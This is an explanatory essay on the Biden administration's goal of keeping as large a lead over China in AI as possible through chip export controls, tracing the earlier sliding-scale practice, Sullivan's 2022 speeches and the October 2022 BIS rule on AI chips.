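# The Biden administration's policy of keeping as large a lead in AI as possible

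## How AI depends on advanced chips, and how the United States controlled their export before 2022

From September 2022 until it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to keep the United States as far ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI) as it could. It did this mainly through export controls, which restricted the sale to China of the chips used to train and run AI models and of the machines that make those chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the aim in a speech, replacing the older aim of staying a couple of chip generations ahead. Understanding this change requires some knowledge of why AI needs these chips, how American export law works, and how officials had used that law since the Cold War.

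### Chips, and the few firms that supply them

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a set of billions of numbers or more. To train it, a developer feeds it text or images, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of that year, performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ such operations a second, so a single A100 at full speed would have needed more than thirty years. Finishing in a month would have required nearly 400 of them at perfect efficiency, and more in practice. Later models need far more arithmetic, so developers link thousands or tens of thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly as they work, so slow links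 between them slow the training. People in the field call the processing power of such clusters "compute".

Logic chips do the calculating. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is a logic chip that handles varied tasks quickly, a few at a time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are logic chips too, but they do many similar calculations at once. Engineers designed them to draw images, but the same ability suits them to deep learning, the method that drives the current AI boom, according to *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Memory chips hold the numbers and pass them to the logic chips, which sit idle if the memory is slow.

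Factories build both kinds on discs of silicon. The work takes about two months and more than 250 steps, according to *Export Controls* (2008), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Machines lay a thin film on the disc, print a pattern on it with light and etch away what the pattern does not protect. They repeat these steps for each layer. The printing is called lithography. Finer printing makes the features smaller, so more components fit on each chip and the chip is more powerful. The industry measures progress in generations, or "nodes", which it names in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The move from 90 to 65 nanometres, for example, was one generation.

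Very few firms can do any of this at the highest level. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factory, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States lead in memory. Five companies dominate chipmaking machinery: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. American firms are strong in other steps. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that US regulators later listed 11 types of advanced equipment with no foreign substitute.

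A handful of governments could deny China the best chips if they agreed to, but their own companies would lose revenue. In 2024 China accounted for as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36% of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to a congressional report summarised in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

### How an export control works

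The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a **control list** of goods, software and technical data that have both civilian and military uses. Each entry gives a technical description and the destinations for which a seller needs permission. Most entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states voluntarily agree on a common list. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that shortly before Biden took office, the controls on exports to China covered field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips that a customer can reconfigure after purchase, but not GPUs. Shops and AI laboratories in China could therefore import American graphics cards without US permission.

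The list covered lithography machines able to print features of 45 nanometres or less. This size was calculated as the wavelength of the light times 0.35, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. Immersion machines, the best of the generation before EUV, use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, just outside the control. But factories can use these machines to make chips down to the 7-nanometre node by exposing the same layer several times.

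A **licence** is the government's permission for a sale that the list restricts. For example, an American company may want to ship rewirable chips to a Chinese maker of telephone equipment. It describes the goods, the buyer and the purpose, and officials from Commerce and other departments decide whether to allow the sale. Approvals for China took four to five weeks on average between 2014 and 2018. A company may also need a licence for something it does inside the United States. If a chip firm in California lets a newly hired Chinese engineer see controlled technical data, the law treats that as an export.

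Officials normally judge a licence application case by case. Under a **presumption of denial**, they refuse it unless the seller shows why the sale deserves an exception. From 2020, for instance, an American toolmaker faced that presumption if its Chinese customer made chips for the army, even when it could have sold the same tool to a purely civilian factory without a licence.

The **Entity List** names foreign organisations. Sellers need a licence to supply them even with goods that anyone else in the country can buy freely, and BIS usually refuses. In 2018 BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that allegedly stole trade secrets from Micron. The company had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing its machines. Applied Materials' staff left the same day, and engineers from KLA, Lam and ASML soon followed. ASML had no obvious obligation to leave, but Khan suggests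 that its lithography machines had little value there without the American equipment. The plant stopped work in 2019.

The **foreign direct product rule** extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or tools, even if the goods never enter the United States. For example, a Taiwanese factory might make a phone processor that a Chinese company designed. If the factory uses American machines, as nearly all chip factories do, the rule can require it to get US government permission before delivering the processor to China.

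### The sliding scale

For thirty years the United States used these powers sparingly against China and loosened the limits as technology advanced. Sullivan later called this a "sliding scale".

A company needed a licence to sell China a computer above a certain speed, and the president raised the limit whenever ordinary machines approached it. The limit rose seven times between 1993 and January 2002, nearly a thousandfold in total, according to GAO's August 2002 audit, *Export Controls*. The last change took it from 85 billion to 190 billion theoretical operations a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* gave technical advances, mass-market sales and supply from abroad as the reasons. This makes some sense, because banning the sale of something the buyer can get elsewhere costs American sellers money and doesn't stop the buyer from getting it.

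The auditors doubted that officials had checked whether this was true. The White House had predicted that ten companies would soon sell servers of the new speed, but by May 2002 only one did. It had also not seriously examined how China's armed forces might use them. The State Department replied that the limit could no longer work anyway, because a buyer could get the same power by linking weaker computers. According to a Defense Department analysis, however, linked machines could not match a single fast one. For AI, at least, the State Department's argument was stronger, because models are trained on linked processors. The limit rose again after Wassenaar meetings in 2009 and 2011, and once more in 2016.

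For chipmaking machines, the scale was an unwritten practice. In March 2001 senior Commerce and Defense officials told auditors that they aimed to keep China's factories at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the world's best. *Export Controls*, a separate GAO audit from April 2002, reported this aim. The departments denied that it was policy, but Commerce admitted in its detailed comments that it applied that limit to certain exports.

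The practice did not achieve its aim. American factories had been between seven and ten years ahead of Chinese ones in 1986, but the gap had shrunk to two years or less, and the best plants in China were at most one generation behind. From 1997 to 2000 the government refused well under 1%, by value, of the machinery and materials it reviewed. When it did refuse, foreign firms sold similar equipment instead. In 1998 it stopped Emcore, of New Jersey, from selling a machine for making specialised semiconductors to a research institute in Hebei, and the institute bought a similar one from the German firm Aixtron. Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's sales, and GAO found that only the United States regarded China's purchases of such equipment as a threat.

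Six years later the leading Chinese chipmaker was at 65 nanometres and American firms were at 45, still one generation apart. GAO's 2008 study found that only about 7% of China's output was within a generation of the state of the art, and most was four to seven generations old. But if the controls were meant to keep China's best factories two generations behind, they had been failing for years before Sullivan abandoned that goal. The government kept loosening them anyway. In 2016 it removed etching machines, an American speciality, from the control list. In 2018 companies filed only seven licence applications to sell chipmaking equipment to China, and the government approved them all.

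Controls on military buyers and military uses remained strict. The rule was generally to approve exports to China, but goods that would directly and significantly help it in areas such as electronic warfare, anti-submarine warfare or air superiority faced longer review or refusal. In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), Wolf, a former BIS official, said that controls after the Cold War covered items with an identifiable link to weapons and deliberately did not single out countries. In 2007 BIS began to exempt trusted Chinese companies from individual licences.

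Under this approach, officials must tell a military customer from a civilian one, which is hard when both use the same chip, and the customer remains free to find a substitute. In 2015 BIS put several of China's national supercomputing centres on the Entity List and cut them off from Intel's processors. Chinese engineers turned to a domestically designed processor and used it to build Sunway TaihuLight, which was the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2016 to 2018.

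### ASML, Huawei and the two-generation goal

The first Trump administration broke with this pattern in two cases. In 2018 Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, bought an EUV machine from ASML. EUV was already on the control list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence. ASML said it had obtained one, but the machine was late and the licence expired. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials showed the prime minister a classified intelligence report, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The Dutch did not renew the licence. China still could not buy EUV machines in mid-2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Sullivan, who did not generally admire Trump's China policy, told The Wire China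 that the Trump administration had pioneered this kind of choke point and that his own team took it further.

The other case was Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2019 with a presumption of denial for licence applications. American suppliers of chip-design software had to stop serving Huawei, and a representative of China's top firm in that field said the firm could not fill the gap. But TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed itself, because the Entity List did not cover goods made abroad, and TSMC could make them in Taiwan. In 2020 BIS issued a foreign direct product rule written for Huawei alone, which barred factories anywhere from using American machines to make chips for it without a licence. Khan thought Huawei might run out of chips.

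The EUV denial kept only one kind of machine from China. The Huawei rule applied to factories all over the world, but only when they supplied Huawei. Neither had a limit that would rise with time. The Biden administration's chip rule of October 2022 would cover all of China and also apply to factories around the world.

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel that Congress had created to advise it and the president, still defined the goal as a relative lead. NSCAI's *The Final Report* urged the country to "stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries" in microelectronics, but the commission proposed much tougher measures than the country had used before. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for sales to China of both EUV and immersion lithography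 machines. The 45-nanometre threshold had not caught the immersion machines. The commission opposed sweeping controls on general-use chips because it expected them to hurt American industry and perhaps weaken the country's position overall. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only that sellers report their sales to China and that the government block the chips' use in mass surveillance.

Robert Work, who led the commission with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, believed that the United States already had a two-generation lead, but that it was fragile because so much of the hardware came from Taiwan. In remarks reproduced by the consulting firm WestExec, he said the country was "110 miles away" from falling two generations behind if China absorbed the island. At the commission's summit that July, according to the White House transcript, Sullivan lamented that America's share of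 chip manufacturing had shrunk by two-thirds since 1990, and promised export controls fit for "intense technology competition". He did not say how large a lead those controls should protect until fourteen months later, when he said that two generations was no longer enough.

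## The September 2022 speech and the "small yard, high fence" formula

Sullivan abandoned the two-generation goal on 16 September 2022, in a speech to a technology summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt had set up to continue NSCAI's work. He spent only a few lines on the change in a long speech that was mostly about investment at home and cooperation with allies. Less than four weeks later he adopted a second formula, "small yard, high fence". The administration was now describing the same policy both as seeking a lead over China with no upper limit and as a promise to restrict only a few technologies.

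### What Sullivan said

In the published text, Sullivan divided the administration's technology strategy into four pillars: investing in American science and industry, training and attracting scientists and engineers, protecting the country's technological advantages, and working with allies. He argued that a few technologies would matter much more than the others, and supposed that 80% of the country's success would depend on 20% of technologies. He chose three families: computing (including microelectronics, quantum information systems and AI), biotechnology, and clean energy. He called them "force multipliers" because progress in them speeds up work in other fields, as when faster computers help biologists find new drugs.

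Under the first pillar, Sullivan pointed to the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed in August. The act provided $52 billion for making and researching chips in the United States, more than the Manhattan Project had cost in real terms. It also authorised the largest annual percentage increase in federal funding for basic research in seventy years, but Congress had still not appropriated that money two years later, as Sullivan complained in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024).

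Most of the speech was about helping the United States advance faster, but Sullivan put the new goal under the third pillar, in a passage on export controls, which widen a lead by slowing the rival down. He said the country had to revisit the "longstanding premise" of keeping "relative" advantages in certain key technologies. Under the old sliding scale, it had needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said the strategic environment had changed and some technologies, "such as advanced logic and memory chips", were so fundamental that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He did not mention China in this passage, give a figure for the lead or discuss what it would cost.

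Sullivan then drew a lesson from the war in Ukraine. Earlier that year, the United States and its allies had cut Russia off from much advanced technology, with what he called the most stringent restrictions ever imposed on a major economy. He said the restrictions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He concluded that export controls could do more than keep technology from a rival. If they were "robust, durable, and comprehensive", they could also impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces on the battlefield.

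Weakening an enemy's army is a different aim from keeping a lead in chips, because it means withholding ordinary chips, including the kind in dishwashers, as well as the best ones. Russia was also an easier case, because the war it started had united the allies against it. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column from the following week, William Reinsch doubted that the allies would do the same to China. He wrote that the controls on Russia were a response to a crisis, while China called for a longer and more carefully constructed strategy. He also objected that Sullivan had not mentioned the cost to American technology companies, which need export revenue and which the country relies on for future inventions.

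### From chips to AI

Sullivan did not mention AI in the passage on the lead. He had listed it earlier as one of several computing technologies. Advanced logic and memory chips go into phones and cars as well as AI data centres, but the administration had already begun to restrict the chips that matter most for AI. In late August the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the A100 or its successor, the H100, and AMD confirmed that it also faced a new licensing requirement. *Running Target*, a note that the research firm Rhodium Group published shortly after the speech, describes both companies' disclosures.

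Two weeks after the speech, Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, answered questions about these restrictions at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He said they covered only the most advanced AI chips on the market, according to the transcript, Brookings' *Global China* (2022). The government had defined those chips by the combination of their computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. That speed matters mainly to developers who link many chips to train a model. Chhabra said, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that the government was concerned about weapons development and about what some countries might do with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

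BIS gave AI more prominence when it explained its 7 October chip rule. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, briefed exporters the following week. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), she cited China's efforts to develop advanced AI as a clear illustration of the concerns behind the rule. She said that advanced chips enable supercomputers, which enable advanced AI, which helps armed forces plan and decide faster. When an exporter asked which parameters of AI the bureau had considered, Kendler replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI.

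The United States restricted chips because it had no direct way to limit how good China's AI models were. A model is a computer file, and Chinese developers can train their own. But they need chips to do so, and officials can measure a chip's performance and stop its shipment.

In early 2026 Sullivan told The Wire China that AI had been the point of the sentence about the lead. He said that even before ChatGPT, he and his colleagues were convinced that AI would transform "basically everything" and that compute was central to an advantage in it. Because he said this after events had made the view look far-sighted, his account needs evidence from the time. The August restrictions and Chhabra's remark about language models provide some, since both came before ChatGPT. But they do not show that AI was the only aim. In 2022 officials talked at least as much about weapons, and the October rule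 also restricted factories that make memory chips for all sorts of uses.

### Two kinds of lead

Chhabra said at Brookings that the administration wanted to "extend absolute advantage" instead of staying a couple of generations ahead. The wording is confusing because every lead is relative to somebody. The two approaches differ in how the limit on sales changes over time.

Under a **relative goal**, the US government picks a fixed number of years and lets China buy chips as good as the world's best were that many years ago. The limit then rises as fast as the world's best chips improve. Under the new goal, which can be called **maximal**, no formula sets the limit. The government may raise it, leave it where it is or lower it, and prefers whichever gives the largest performance gap between the best chip in the world and the best chip China may buy.

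Suppose that chip performance doubles every two years and that each doubling counts as a generation. Under a two-generation rule, China may always buy chips up to a quarter as powerful as the best. If the government instead freezes the limit at a quarter of today's best, the same sales are allowed at first, but after four years China may only buy chips up to a sixteenth as powerful as the best, and after ten years less than a hundredth.

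A relative goal also gives officials a stopping point. Once China is two generations behind, they can approve sales at that level, because refusing them would not advance the policy. Under a maximal goal, no gap is enough, so officials always have a reason to refuse the next sale. The only reasons to allow it are to avoid losing revenue for American firms, quarreling with allies, provoking retaliation, or helping Chinese competitors. Sullivan did not specify how to weigh these reasons, beyond saying that the lead should be as large as "possible".

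He still expected the government to consider the policy's downsides. In October 2024, an interviewer asked him how he weighed the price that consumers pay for economic and technological security. He answered that every policy involves trade-offs, because "you can't just go to a corner solution" (Brookings 2024), which in economics means pursuing a single good and giving up all of another. He did not say how much revenue or goodwill an extra year of lead was worth. Without some such figure, two officials who accept the goal can disagree completely about where to set the limit.

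Limiting chip sales no longer holds China back if Chinese factories can make better chips than the ones China may buy. To keep the largest lead, the United States therefore also has to slow the factories by controlling the machines, parts and expertise they need. Before the October rule, Rhodium Group inferred from the speech and press reports that the administration wanted to freeze Chinese logic chips at 14 nanometres, a level SMIC had already reached, instead of moving the threshold as technology advanced. International controls at the time targeted much more advanced chips, of 5 nanometres and below. The October rule did set its threshold for logic factories at 16 or 14 nanometres.

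Rhodium also listed the untested assumptions behind such a policy. China would have to absorb the restrictions while struggling to innovate around them. Allied governments would have to follow the American lead, and their companies would have to avoid designing American parts out of their products. A later, more hawkish administration would have to resist using the same tools for something more extreme. The relative goal also depended on some of these assumptions, but less heavily, because it let China buy chips that were only a little out of date, which gave everyone less reason to look for a way around the restrictions.

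### The officials' reasons

Kendler tied the October rule to Sullivan's speech, repeating his words about the largest possible lead and telling exporters that the new measures were meant to achieve it.

Her first reason was China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which the government tries to remove the barriers between military research and civilian research and business. The older American practice depended on telling the military and civilian sides apart. If an army can obtain whatever a civilian company buys, a licence for the company is in effect a licence for the army, and the safe course is to refuse both. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, disputes this reasoning in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, an essay from early 2026. He says military-civil fusion is a vague policy and armed forces everywhere draw on civilian technology. This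 may be true, but American officials cared about whether the chips could reach China's army, which doesn't depend on whether China's policy is unusual.

Kendler then said that the army and the state could use AI to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to help with radar, jamming and signals interception. They could also use it to recognise faces for abusive surveillance and to spread disinformation. In support, she quoted NSCAI's description of AI as the "quintessential 'dual-use' technology", from the same report in which NSCAI had set the goal at two generations.

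The reasons on this list don't all support the same goal. In electronic warfare, one side's radar works against the other side's jammer, so a bigger lead is plausibly better. But a camera network that identifies dissidents is just as oppressive whether American chips are two generations ahead or five. Worries like this justify keeping China below a fixed level of capability, and the lead then grows as a by-product.

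Officials said less about why a two-generation lead was no longer enough. In September, Sullivan described a competitor that was determined to overtake the United States and would devote "nearly limitless resources" to it. In October, the administration's national security strategy described China as the only country with both the intent to reshape the international order and the growing capacity to do so. These are reasons to take the contest more seriously, but they don't establish how large a lead is needed. The sliding scale's poor record doesn't establish that either, since it could equally have been a reason to enforce the old goal properly.

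Sullivan's term "force multipliers" suggests the best argument for a larger lead. If better chips speed up research in every other field, a gap in chips produces further gaps elsewhere, and these accumulate. The argument fits AI well because developers can usually use more computing power. Sullivan only hinted at this argument in 2022, but he made it openly in 2026, when he told The Wire China that a significant lead in compute would help the United States "sustain and extend" a lead in AI.

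Chhabra was more specific. He said the administration looked to restrict technologies that other technologies depend on and that a country cannot easily learn to make for itself. Restricting something that China could copy overnight would achieve nothing, he said, and neither would a control that handed an American firm's sales to a foreign competitor. Emcore had lost a sale this way in 1998. Chipmaking equipment met Chhabra's test better than almost anything else, since it takes years and enormous sums to reproduce, but controlling it required the agreement of the other countries that make it. He had spoken by phone with an important ally about this at half past six on the morning of the event.

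He also connected the new goal to investment. Export controls cover goods and technical knowledge, but an American investor can help a Chinese start-up without exporting either. The investor brings experience in building companies, and its involvement encourages others to invest. Chhabra called this "technology acceleration" and said that existing law did not deal with it. His concern follows from the maximal goal, because a government that wants the largest possible lead has to worry about anything that speeds up its rival, not only what the rival buys.

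### Where the yard and the fence came from

The people who first talked about a small yard and a high fence wanted fewer export controls. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (2010), Robert Gates, President Obama's secretary of defence, argued that the government was controlling far too much. He recalled that when he tracked illicit technology transfers at the CIA in the 1980s, his staff wasted their time on things anyone could buy at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. The government was still reviewing tens of thousands of applications a year for exports to European Union and NATO countries, and it approved well over 95% of them. Even after approving the sale of an F-16, it licensed the aircraft's latches and lug nuts separately. Gates wanted "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items", so that officials could concentrate on what mattered.

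Officials soon added a yard to the image. In November 2010 Kevin Wolf, then an assistant secretary of commerce, told a conference in London that Gates had called for a "higher fence around a smaller yard", according to *Prepared Text of Remarks of Assistant Secretary Kevin Wolf* (2010). The Obama White House said it aimed to build "high walls around a smaller yard". Others spoke of "higher fences around fewer items", according to the Arms Control Association's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul*.

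The reformers also planned to remove items from the yard over time. Gates wanted several tiers of control, with items moving to lighter tiers as they became less sensitive. Wolf explained that the top tier would hold weapons of mass destruction and items that gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and were available almost exclusively from it. Officials would revise the lists as technology matured or became widely available. The original small yard was thus a version of the sliding scale, with the tightest controls on the newest technology and looser ones as it aged.

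In late 2018 Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations and Samm Sacks of CSIS applied the idea to China in an article, a copy of which appears in Majalla as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. They opposed the Trump administration's moves to separate the American and Chinese technology industries. They wanted the government to decide which technologies mattered most for national security and where China was furthest behind, and so most likely to steal, and then to follow what Gates had termed a "small yard, high fence" approach, protecting a few technologies aggressively. People often credit Sacks with inventing the policy, as *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) does, but she and Laskai credited Gates.

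In their article, Laskai and Sacks also gave a reason to oppose what Sullivan later did with the phrase. They wrote that American chip companies such as Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel earned large profits in China and spent much of the money on research, so restricting their sales would damage their ability to innovate. On this view, trade with China helps to produce the American lead. Reinsch made much the same point after the September speech, when he wrote that Sullivan had abandoned the country's long-standing policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items".

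Sullivan spoke again less than a month later, at Georgetown University on 12 October, the day the administration released its national security strategy and five days after BIS issued the chip rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy* (2022), he said that think tanks, universities and conferences had cited the "small yard, high fence" idea for years and added, "We are now implementing it." He said the yard had to contain the "chokepoints" of foundational technologies, meaning the things a rival needs and can get from only a few suppliers. He justified the chip rule by the technology's military uses, such as hypersonic missiles and autonomous weapons, and by its use in mass surveillance. When he described the rule, he did not repeat his earlier statement about the size of the lead.

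By the following spring the emphasis had moved further towards restraint. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), a speech at Brookings on 27 April, Sullivan denied Beijing's charge that the United States was imposing a "technology blockade", and pointed out that trade between the two countries had reached a record the year before. He said the controls covered a "narrow slice of technology" and would stay focused on technology that "could tilt the military balance". This is a more demanding standard than the largest possible lead, which he had set as the goal in September 2022, because an official who wants to block a sale has to show how it could tilt the military balance, not just that it would help China catch up.

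Sullivan returned to Brookings on 23 October 2024 and explained how the administration decided what belonged in the yard. According to the text of his remarks, officials asked at least four questions:

- Which sensitive technologies are, or are likely to become, foundational to national security?
- In which of them does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors will try hardest to erase, and in which is it behind and open to coercion?
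- Can competitors quickly find substitutes, at home or in other countries?
- How broad and how durable a coalition could the United States build around a control?

He said that the fence was high, the yard was small and "we're not looking to expand it needlessly". The questions are sensible and would have spared earlier governments some pointless refusals. But they only help officials decide what to put into the yard, not how far behind China should be in each technology or when an item has become ordinary enough to take out.

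### Whether the two formulas fit together

In 2026, an interviewer for The Wire China told Sullivan that he had called for the largest possible lead and, a month later, for a small yard, "which seems quite different". Sullivan answered that the yard was small because it held only "exquisite high-end technologies" with national security uses. He said the United States still sold China many kinds of chips for games, electronics and other commercial uses, but withheld the best chipmaking tools and the GPUs that matter for training the most advanced AI models. Within that restricted set, it wanted a wide gap and would not simply sell whatever was one generation old. He denied that this amounted to a Cold War policy of selling China no technology.

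The answer is logically sound, because one formula concerns how many technologies the government restricts and the other concerns how far behind it wants China to be in each. A government can restrict very few technologies and restrict them severely. Triolo nevertheless calls the administration's position "somewhat contradictory", because officials described biotechnology and green technology as national security concerns alongside chips, which made the yard enormous. That goes too far as a reading of the September speech. Sullivan named biotechnology and clean energy as fields in which the country should lead, and he mostly proposed public investment for them. His examples for export controls were chips, although he introduced them with "such as", which left the list open.

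The combination is harder to sustain than Sullivan's answer suggests, partly because a wide gap in a single product requires control over many others. To hold back China's AI chips, the United States had to restrict the machines that make them, and then the parts that Chinese firms might use to build such machines. The October rule's restriction on those parts covered every item subject to American export law, however ordinary. Rhodium Group had warned that many components of chipmaking tools serve both old and new production lines, so a strict limit on advanced chips would disrupt the supply of simple ones. Even if the yard contains only a few technologies that the government wants to protect, protecting them can mean barring companies from selling a much wider range of goods.

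The other difficulty is that a fixed limit catches more products every year, because ordinary products improve. If performance doubles every two years, a graphics card with an eighth of the permitted performance today will have a successor at the limit in six years. Gates and Wolf had avoided this problem by removing items from the yard as they aged. Sullivan kept their image but dropped the sliding scale. Triolo similarly argues that without a clear definition of "advanced" and regular updating, the yard "ends up expanding massively". The administration could have kept the yard small by raising its limits from time to time, but that would also have raised the level permitted to China, and the lead would no longer have been as large as possible.

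Geoffrey Gertz made a different criticism in CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024). He wrote that the strategy had made sense at first but pursued two goals "inherently in conflict", a fundamental shift in the competition over technology and an undisturbed world economy. The administration could achieve some of each, so the argument was over how much trade to give up for how large a lead, and the formulas provided no way to decide this.

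Sullivan has also defended the small yard as a way to discourage retaliation. China could restrict exports that the United States needed, notably rare earths, the metals that go into magnets for motors and missiles. He told The Wire China that by restricting little, the administration showed China that it could do much more and was choosing not to, which gave Beijing a reason to respond carefully. In Schneider's *ChinaTalk* podcast interview *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan said that he and his colleagues had considered the risk of retaliation before issuing the controls and had designed them to avoid a "massive counterreaction".

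By the logic of deterrence, a government that has already cut off everything has nothing left to threaten. This reasoning also gives the small yard a purpose beyond reassuring American exporters. Sullivan gave both interviews after Trump's 2025 tariffs had provoked a much fiercer Chinese response, a comparison that favours his own approach. In his speeches of October 2022 and April 2023, he had presented the narrowness of the controls mainly as a sign that they were about security and that ordinary trade would continue. He could hardly have announced a fear of retaliation at the time, so his silence is only weak evidence against the later account.

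The plan required Beijing to believe that the restraint would last, and the September speech made that harder. Chinese officials had heard the president's national security adviser say that the United States wanted to be as far ahead as possible, and they could not know which further restrictions he would consider possible the next year.

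## The October 2022 rule and its fixed limits on chips

The government began restricting AI chips three weeks before Sullivan's speech, by writing to the two American companies that sold them. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that it would immediately need a licence for any future export of the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to the Nvidia filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the order also covered any later Nvidia chip that roughly matched or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip data rate. AMD had to stop sending its MI250 to China but expected to keep selling the older MI100 there. *U.S. officials order Nvidia to halt sales of top AI chips* (Nellis and Lee, 2022) reports that the Commerce Department would not disclose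 its criteria.

Export lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. BIS may send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a military user, though it rarely does, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). A letter takes effect at once, and the government need not publish it. But the letters could only be a stopgap, because each binds only the company that receives it, and another company could still have sold an equally powerful chip to China.

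Nvidia had booked about $400 million of sales of the affected chips to China that quarter, roughly 7% of its forecast revenue. It would lose this revenue only if customers turned down its weaker chips, and a financial analyst told Nellis and Lee that the loss was "manageable". Chinese customers faced a greater risk, since analysts expected the order to hit almost every large Chinese company that ran a public cloud or trained advanced AI models (Horwitz, 2022, *U.S. export ban on some advanced AI chips*). China's foreign ministry accused the United States of attempting a "tech blockade", a charge Sullivan denied the following April.

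The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the general rule on 7 October. The controls on chipmaking tools and factories took effect that day, those on the activities of Americans five days later, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. The bureau cited urgency and invited comments on the rule only after issuing it. Its justification was much like the one Kendler gave exporters. The bureau stressed the design of nuclear weapons and missiles, and quoted an American intelligence assessment that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The bureau did not say how far behind it wanted China to be.

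### The test for AI chips

The rule adds an entry for AI chips to the control list. A chip needs a licence for China if it meets both of these conditions:

- It can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting traffic in both directions but not traffic to working memory.
- It has a processing score of 4,800 or more.

The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Most AI chips can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a plain count of operations would depend on which bit length the maker chose to advertise. Multiplying by bit length removes most of this effect. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip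 scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters must use the manufacturer's highest claimed speed but leave out any gain from skipping zeros, a shortcut that can double the advertised figure. Regulators later named this measure total processing performance, or TPP.

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4% over the limit. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently set both limits to catch this chip. By the same calculation, the rule covered AMD's MI250, which scores about 5,800, but not its MI100, which scores less than 3,000.

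BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence for chips over both limits, whoever the buyer is. Under the rule, even an American company running a data centre in China could no longer buy them. Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at CSIS, concluded in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) that the administration had given up on separating military from commercial buyers of such chips. He explained that after the government stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015, the university bought them through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers.

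The rule applied only to chips with both high performance and fast links to other chips. The condition on link speed let BIS restrict the chips in AI data centres without restricting those in games consoles. A console uses only one powerful chip, which has little need to exchange data quickly with others.

The rule also left Nvidia an easy way to keep selling AI chips in China. On 7 November the company confirmed that it was selling a new chip there, the A800. Its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the A100's 600, according to a Chinese distributor's specifications cited in Lee (2022), *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*. Its other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The A800 therefore still scored about 4,992,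 over the processing limit, but it needed no licence as an AI chip because its links were too slow to meet the rule's other condition. Nvidia stressed that customers could not reprogram the chip to exceed the limit, which mattered legally because the rule also covers chips that are "programmable" to reach 600.

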